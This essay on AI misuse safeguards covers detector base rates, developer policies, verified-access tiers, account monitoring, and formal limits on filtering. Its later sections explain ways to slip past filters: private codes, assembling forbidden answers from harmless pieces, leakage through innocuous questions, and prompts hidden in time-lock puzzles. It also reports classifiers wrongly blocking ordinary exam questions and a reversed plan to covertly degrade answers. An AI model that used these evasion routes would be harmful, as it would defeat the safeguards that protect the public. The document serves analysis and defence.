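The detector is still useful, since a flagged asker is about 98 times as likely to be malicious as a random one. But it should change the developer's decision only when the harm a malicious asker could do with the answer is between 101 and about 990,000 times the good it does an innocent one. Below that range, the developer does best to answer everyone, flagged or not. Telling a cheat how to open the goblin's gate surely falls here. Above the range, as might be the case for a weapon, the developer should refuse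 everyone, including the people the detector cleared.

That is a wide range, but the example favours the detector because it assumes that malicious askers keep writing in the way it was trained to recognise. If half of them learn to sound innocent, the detector catches about half as many and still flags the same 9,999 innocent people.

The arithmetic also shows why the penalty should be proportionate to the evidence. Banning 99 innocent people to stop one malicious person would be hard to defend, but giving all 100 a somewhat more careful answer might be justified.

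### One answer for everyone who might ask

A developer can also stop trying to guess each person's purpose. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in a given context, and to choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but should help with others even if most askers mean ill, because the tasks are so harmless or so useful. This constitution sets out the model's values and is separate from the rules Anthropic uses to train classifiers.

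In the example above, this means using only the first row of the table. Without a detector, the developer should answer everyone if the possible harm is less than 9,999 times the benefit and refuse everyone if it is more. In practice, the developer can also have the model give a partial answer, such as a safe-completion.

Under this approach, a user can't change the policy by falsely claiming that the answer is for a crossword, since Claude has already accounted for people who would make that claim. Claude can also refuse a question without implying that the user means harm, because the refusal is based on what someone could do with the answer. The drawback is that honest specialists can't get an answer that is too dangerous to give to everyone who might ask.

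The constitution still allows Claude to give some weight to the individual. A stated wish to hurt someone is a reason to refuse help that Claude would otherwise give. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about medicines, although Anthropic warns that people may pose as doctors. Such context changes the group of people who might plausibly be writing. A question about a lethal dose probably comes from a different mix of people on a hospital's internal system than on a public website.

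OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, reaches similar results with a different rule. It tells the model to generally assume goodwill, since the model often can't know how someone will use an answer, but to refuse or limit its help when an illicit purpose is clear. This rule starts with a presumption about the person asking, whereas Anthropic's considers everyone who might send the same message. The two should differ most when the message doesn't look suspicious but a rare misuse would be catastrophic. Assuming goodwill doesn't protect against that misuse, so OpenAI has to rely on separate limits on what the model may say to anyone.

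Both documents guide the model's own judgement, but neither gives it a way to verify a user's claim. To treat a real doctor differently from an impostor, the developer has to find out who is asking.

### One model under two names

Anthropic has built its releases around that distinction. In June 2026 it launched two products on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, with its classifiers in place. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The company has kept this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current pair as the same model too.

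The subject of a flagged request now determines which weaker model answers it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Opus 4.8 handles flagged requests about hacking, and Opus 5 handles those about biology and some kinds of AI development. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model replied. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

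Rerouting makes the false alarms in the arithmetic above easier to tolerate. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. If 5% had triggered and 1 session in 10,000 was malicious, even a classifier that caught every malicious session would have flagged 499 innocent ones for each of them. Refusing to answer in all those sessions would have been a serious burden on innocent users, but an answer from Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model, is a much smaller one. Rerouting also withholds from malicious users only the ability that worries Anthropic, since they could already buy access to Opus 4.8.

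The safeguards somewhat reduce performance for users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. The two are versions of the same model, so the difference presumably comes mostly from tasks on which the safeguards were triggered and Opus did the work.

A user can at least see this kind of restriction. Someone who gets a worse answer without being told doesn't know to appeal or go elsewhere. Anthropic first planned to secretly restrict Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, by altering prompts or steering the model to do worse work. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the launch text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Within 48 hours it reversed the decision and made the restriction visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new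 AI safety fables* had accepted the visible filters as Anthropic's right, though a frustrating one, but called the limits on AI development the damaging part of the release.

### Who gets the fuller answer?

A user has to apply to get more than Fable allows for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, which have been in force since October.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Users allowed |
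|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 |

Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details, and those applying for the second level also need proof such as professional accreditation. Anthropic reviews applications for the third level with the US government. Every level still prohibits extortion, attacks that cause physical damage and "any request with stated malicious intent". The last rule applies only when people state their intent, so above the first level Anthropic relies mainly on checking who is asking.

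In 2026, OpenAI also began focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to identical prompts vary with access. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined to produce a working demonstration of a published software flaw and offered defensive alternatives, but it produced the demonstration for a verified defender. When the verified defender then asked it to try the demonstration on a live system, GPT-5.5 declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, complied. OpenAI says this version is trained mainly to refuse less and isn't meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

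SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, removes many of the filters that block security questions and has a level called Blue for most defenders. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes a higher level, Red, with models trained specially for security research. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to Blue members later.

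Verification can lower the share of users who are malicious, though it doesn't reveal any individual's purpose. Suppose the checks turn away 90% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones. If 1 applicant in 10,000 is malicious, about 1 approved user in 80,000 will be, so a developer can justify answering riskier questions from this group. But people who want to do harm have more reason to apply than the average user, so the malicious share of applicants may be much higher than 1 in 10,000. Malicious applicants who get through also receive more dangerous help than they could have had without applying.

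### Watching the account

A developer who can't learn someone's purpose from one message may be able to infer it from many, but this requires keeping the messages. Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic has by default kept all conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The company says it doesn't train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. Ending a session after repeated flags also relies on evidence from several messages, but within one conversation.

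OpenAI changes its model's behaviour based on what it infers about the user. It makes Astra stricter with users flagged as high risk. It also trains Astra to apply stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and age-restricted goods when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. If the age prediction is wrong, an adult usually gets an answer suited to a teenager. That consequence is mild, as the base-rate arithmetic suggests it should be when the evidence is weak.

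### Wrong blocks and appeals

Early users of Fable 5 had many harmless requests blocked. In seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester gave the model 120 ordinary multiple-choice exam questions in June 2026, and it blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and took place before the biology classifier was retrained.

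The safeguards have become more precise. Anthropic says users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, partly because the company now lets the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. But according to Anthropic, the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A user may not have typed the offending text, because the checks also cover files and web pages that the model opens. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those about biology, to make coordinated attacks more expensive, so users in those categories are charged even when their harmless requests are blocked by mistake.

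Someone whom the classifiers wrongly block can send feedback. Members of the verification programme have a better option, a form for asking Anthropic's staff to review a particular block. Anthropic (2026) offered the form in an email to a customer, which said that members could still run into false alarms.

Anthropic has published figures for appeals against account bans, a much heavier penalty than blocking a single request. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for the previous half-year. About 3–4% of appeals therefore succeeded, but this doesn't show what share of all bans were right, because about 95% or more of the banned users never appealed and Anthropic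 judged the appeals itself. The figures also cover every kind of violation and don't measure how often classifiers wrongly block a request.

### Privacy, exclusion and borrowed accounts

Acting on identity requires people to give up some privacy. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day retention rule came alongside a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to possible government access. As Forrester describes it, the order covers models rather than customers' conversations, so the connection is speculative. Still, a law firm or hospital has good reason to object to any stored copy. Anthropic's answer is a system that lets business customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects secrets better, but it makes the customer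 the first to judge its own employees.

Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the Cyber Verification Program to the checks that banks run on customers. A bank learns what is normal for each customer so that unusual activity stands out. This approach creates a problem for security researchers, whose normal work looks like an attack.

Independent researchers stand to lose the most from verification requirements. The process works well for some of them. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and who had approval by the afternoon, and notes that the system couldn't tell who the researcher was until verification. But individuals can now get only the lowest level of access, however skilled they are, so somebody who writes exploits alone for a living can't qualify for a higher one. A small testing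 firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. A developer can't easily verify a talented teenager in Lagos, and some of the people best at finding software flaws start out with no employer or certificates.

Vetting also can't confirm that the person using an account is the one who opened it. An unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 with the help of a contractor's access. Anthropic says that companies copying its models on an industrial scale often use thousands of fake accounts, which also makes it impossible to judge purpose from one account's history. Developers have responded by making accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals with access to its most permissive models to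 use phishing-resistant logins, and Anthropic requires the same at its upper access levels, along with background checks and company-controlled devices. None of this stops a verified employee from asking a question on a friend's behalf. The developer must then judge the request itself, with fewer safeguards than it would have for a stranger.

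## Is there a limit to what any filter can catch?

Every check described so far has missed something, but possibly only because nobody has built a good enough one. Several researchers have tried to prove that no filter can catch everything. Each proof depends on assumptions, some of which fit computer programs or secret codes much better than a riddle about the wizards' bank.

### Programs that no filter can judge

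*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates rules about strings of text, which a name filter can enforce, from rules about meaning, which it argues no filter can enforce reliably. Its first argument concerns answers that contain computer code.

Suppose a rule forbids programs that ever print "goblin", and a user asks for a program that searches for a solution to a hard puzzle and prints "goblin" if it finds one. To apply the rule correctly, a filter has to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. A filter that could do this for every program of this kind could also determine whether any given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this last problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, except those that have the same answer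 for all programs.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that tests even numbers greater than 2 one after another and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper was written. Running a program long enough will expose any forbidden action it takes, but no amount of running can confirm that every safe program is safe, because a program that has done nothing forbidden so far might still do so at the next step.

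Checking whether a program keeps a secret is harder still. Pérez-Acle counts a program as keeping a secret if it publishes the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and an output that seems missing may only be late. So no procedure can confirm every leak or every case of secrecy.

None of this makes ordinary prose undecidable. As Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, real computers have limited memory and real answers have limited length, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. If programs may run for only a minute, a filter can run each one for a minute and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can't be both always right and much faster than that, because someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. This limit matters to a developer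 whose model writes code, but it has almost no bearing on riddles.

A developer can also avoid the problem by accepting only programs of a simple, recognisable form, though this means rejecting some safe ones. Similarly, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard, but that people can build AI systems from parts they have already proved to meet it.

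Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, tries to extend the limits to requests in ordinary language in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Vassilev identifies ambiguity as the main weakness of filters, which seems right, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some forbidden requests will evade any set of rules. However, the proof shows only that one cannot prove a certain statement about the length of the shortest program that could print a forbidden request. A filter doesn't need that length to identify the request as forbidden, so the theorem doesn't establish Vassilev's conclusion.

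### Private codes

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* applies to ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a user has told a model to write "Tuesday" whenever it means goblins. The reply "Tuesday" then breaks a rule against goblins, but a filter that reads only the reply can't detect this. The same is true of any other reply, because some user might have a code that turns it into a forbidden one. A filter that must block every reply a user could decode into a forbidden idea must therefore block every reply or none.

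The proof assumes that the model can apply any code it is given and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. It also requires the filter to reject anything that *might* be forbidden. Real filters can go by likelihood instead, and allow a reply such as "Tuesday" because it is unlikely to be code for something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues also note that the result doesn't cover checks that read the request as well as the answer. An exchange classifier reads both, so its input may include the user's explanation of the code.

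A riddle that ordinary readers understand isn't a private code. Anyone who has read Harry Potter can work out who runs the wizards' bank, and a filter could use the same knowledge. The reply "The second one" is closer to a code, but only if the filter checks it without the question.

### Permitted answers that add up to a forbidden one

A better understanding of each message doesn't help if every message really is harmless. A user could ask for a picture of a red cap, then for a bushy moustache and a pair of blue overalls, each in a separate conversation, and assemble Mario at home. No reasonable filter would block any of these pictures. Glukhov and colleagues describe the forbidden whole as

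w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where e₁ to eₙ are the permitted pieces and S is the way they fit together. The filter can check each piece, but it never sees S, which may exist only in the user's head. Glukhov and colleagues find the same loophole in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots that may not harm people each carry out a step that seems innocent, and together they poison someone.

The argument doesn't depend on cryptography and applies to both riddles and plain questions, but the user has to know S. Every model must be free to write single letters, but the letters of "goblin" are useless to someone who doesn't know which ones to ask for or in what order. Anyone who can assemble Mario from a cap, a moustache and overalls already knows what he looks like, and gains only the drawing. The danger is greatest when the pieces are hard to obtain and the way to combine them is common knowledge. Glukhov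 and colleagues say that developers have to assess this case by case.

### Measuring what the asker learns

If harmless answers can add up to a forbidden one, a developer needs a way to measure how much each contributes. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) propose measuring what the asker learns, regardless of the words used. They compare how strongly the asker believes the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the conversation.

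Suppose a game's password is one of 64 equally likely concepts, and the answer is "goblin". At first a player gives it a probability of 1/64. The model hints that the thing guards gold, which leaves only goblins and dragons, so the probability rises to 1/2. That is 32 times as high, and because 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times, the hint has revealed 5 bits of information about the password:

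log₂((1/2) / (1/64)) = log₂ 32 = 5

Learning the password for certain would take 6 bits. The word "goblin" never appears, so a name filter would count no leak at all.

Five innocent yes-or-no answers can reveal as much as the hint. The player might ask whether the thing is alive, whether it appears in folklore, and so on. If each question rules out half of the remaining concepts, each answer reveals one bit.

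Glukhov and colleagues don't use the number of bits alone as their measure of risk. An asker whose belief in the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.009 gains as many bits as one whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the first is still almost certain to be wrong. They therefore multiply the bits by the final probability:

leakage = p_after × log₂(p_after / p_before)

The table applies both measures to the password game.

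| Yes-or-no answers | Concepts left | Probability of "goblin" | Bits revealed | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/16 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6.00 |

The first answer adds little to the weighted score, although it reveals as many bits as the sixth. An answer that raises a newcomer's chance of guessing correctly from 1/64 to 1/32 scores 0.03, but one that raises a well-informed player's chance from 1/4 to 1/2 scores 0.5. A developer who wants to cap the leakage of each answer must therefore consider people who already know a lot. The guarantee in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* must hold for every starting belief the developer considers possible, and in real conversations nobody can list those beliefs with confidence.

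Glukhov and colleagues show that a cap is possible in principle. Their example is a system that sometimes returns the model's answer and otherwise returns nothing. If the worst possible answer would score 2.5 and the developer allows an average of 0.25, the system may answer one time in ten. Ordinary users whose questions fall under the cap also get an answer only one time in ten, which makes the model a tenth as useful to them. The researchers prove that every such cap involves some trade-off. Roughly, people can learn little more than the cap allows unless what they want to know differs from the forbidden knowledge.

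The reasoning comes from research on privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise databases by deleting names, the privacy equivalent of a name filter, but people could still identify individuals from unusual combinations of the remaining details. Researchers responded with *differential privacy*, which adds controlled noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person. In their experiments, Glukhov and colleagues also found that harmless-looking questions generally extracted more hazardous knowledge than a standard jailbreak and triggered fewer warnings.

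A later result suggests that a model can leak a secret even in answers unrelated to it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, recovered up to 82% of the four-digit secrets held by one model from its replies to harmless requests. They attribute this to the model's tendency to avoid the protected number, much as a model can give away the password "goblin" by discussing every other creature. Replies can therefore leak a secret without containing any hint that an ordinary reader would notice.

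### Guards with less computing power than the model

A guard can fail because it lacks a fact, such as who runs the wizards' bank. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a guard can also fail because it lacks computing time, however much information it has.

Their proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, a tool from cryptography. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of computation, which nobody can shorten by using more computers at once. Suppose an attacker hides a forbidden request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the guard doesn't. The guard has to judge the prompt without solving the puzzle, and Ball and colleagues show how to make the prompt look so much like an innocent one that the guard can't even tell it contains a puzzle. The model then solves the puzzle and answers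 the hidden request.

This limit depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. The guard must run much faster than the model and have no access to its internal activity. It must also let through a wide variety of innocent prompts, since it could otherwise catch every harmful prompt by blocking everything.

Even then, the theorem shows only that there is *some* model that no such guard can protect. The researchers construct one that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside them. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. The theorem rules out a fast external filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model. It doesn't show that every filter fails on every model, so the headline *Cryptographers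 Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) overstates the result.

The theorem applies to encoded text, not to riddles that ordinary readers understand. People who have read the books can solve the riddle about the bank in a second, and a guard that doesn't know the answer won't find it by computing for longer. The tests described earlier suggest that small guards understand hints less well than the best models do. Training may narrow that gap, but no amount of it would let a guard solve a time-lock puzzle early.

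Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters on answers, even those with more computing power than the model. It applies only when neither the filter nor the model can work out whether an answer is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of customer. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem hardly matters for a rule against describing goblins.

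Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, question the setting of this second theorem. The proof needs a model that hides messages in its answers that only the judge of harm can read. They argue that such a model already fails to behave correctly when nobody is attacking it. They also prove that if a filter reliably enforces one requirement and a model reliably meets another, the two together satisfy both. But this doesn't tell a developer how to build a reliable filter, and Villa and colleagues accept that such a filter may have to be about as complex as the model.

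Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) conclude in the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, that the resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. The input theorem supports a narrower claim, because it compares how much computation a guard and a model can use on a prompt, not how much a company spends on research. The theorem also doesn't rule out probes that read the model's activity, since the model may already have solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues recommend access to a model's internals.

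### What attackers still have to pay

A worst-case proof shows that a filter can fail, but not how often people will find the cases where it does. Pérez-Acle measured how often safety tests failed on 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% of which broke a safety rule. Among the longest programs, a test that checked only the first eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while a test that checked 128 steps missed none at any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This should reassure developers worried about accidents more than those worried about attackers, because attackers don't choose their programs at random.

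Attackers still have to find a case that works, and Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show them how. He adds that a developer who keeps adding newly discovered attacks to the rules forces them to start again. Anthropic's tests showed that disguise can also make a model's answers less accurate, though a simple riddle probably wouldn't. Because of their own impossibility results, Glukhov and colleagues want developers to treat restrictions as a computer security problem. Security specialists are used to problems with no complete solution and manage them with access controls and monitoring.

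*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) estimates the delay by measuring the average information in each reply and calculating the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. In the password game, a player who gets one bit per reply needs six replies to be certain of the password. If the developer reduces this to a tenth of a bit, the player needs at least 60, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice what the player is doing.

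The developer can notice it only by looking at the requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* found that many existing defences struggled to identify patterns of misuse, but checks on a user's whole stream of requests showed promise. In the password game, a monitor that added up the bits could stop answering after three questions, when eight concepts were left. That would help only if the game also limited guesses, because a player who could try all eight would find the right one in 4.5 attempts on average.

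A simple filter is enough for some rules, despite the proofs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each reply for known secret strings let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. Such a filter suits a long random access key, which is hard to convey without writing it out, but not the password "goblin", which five yes-or-no answers can nearly reveal.
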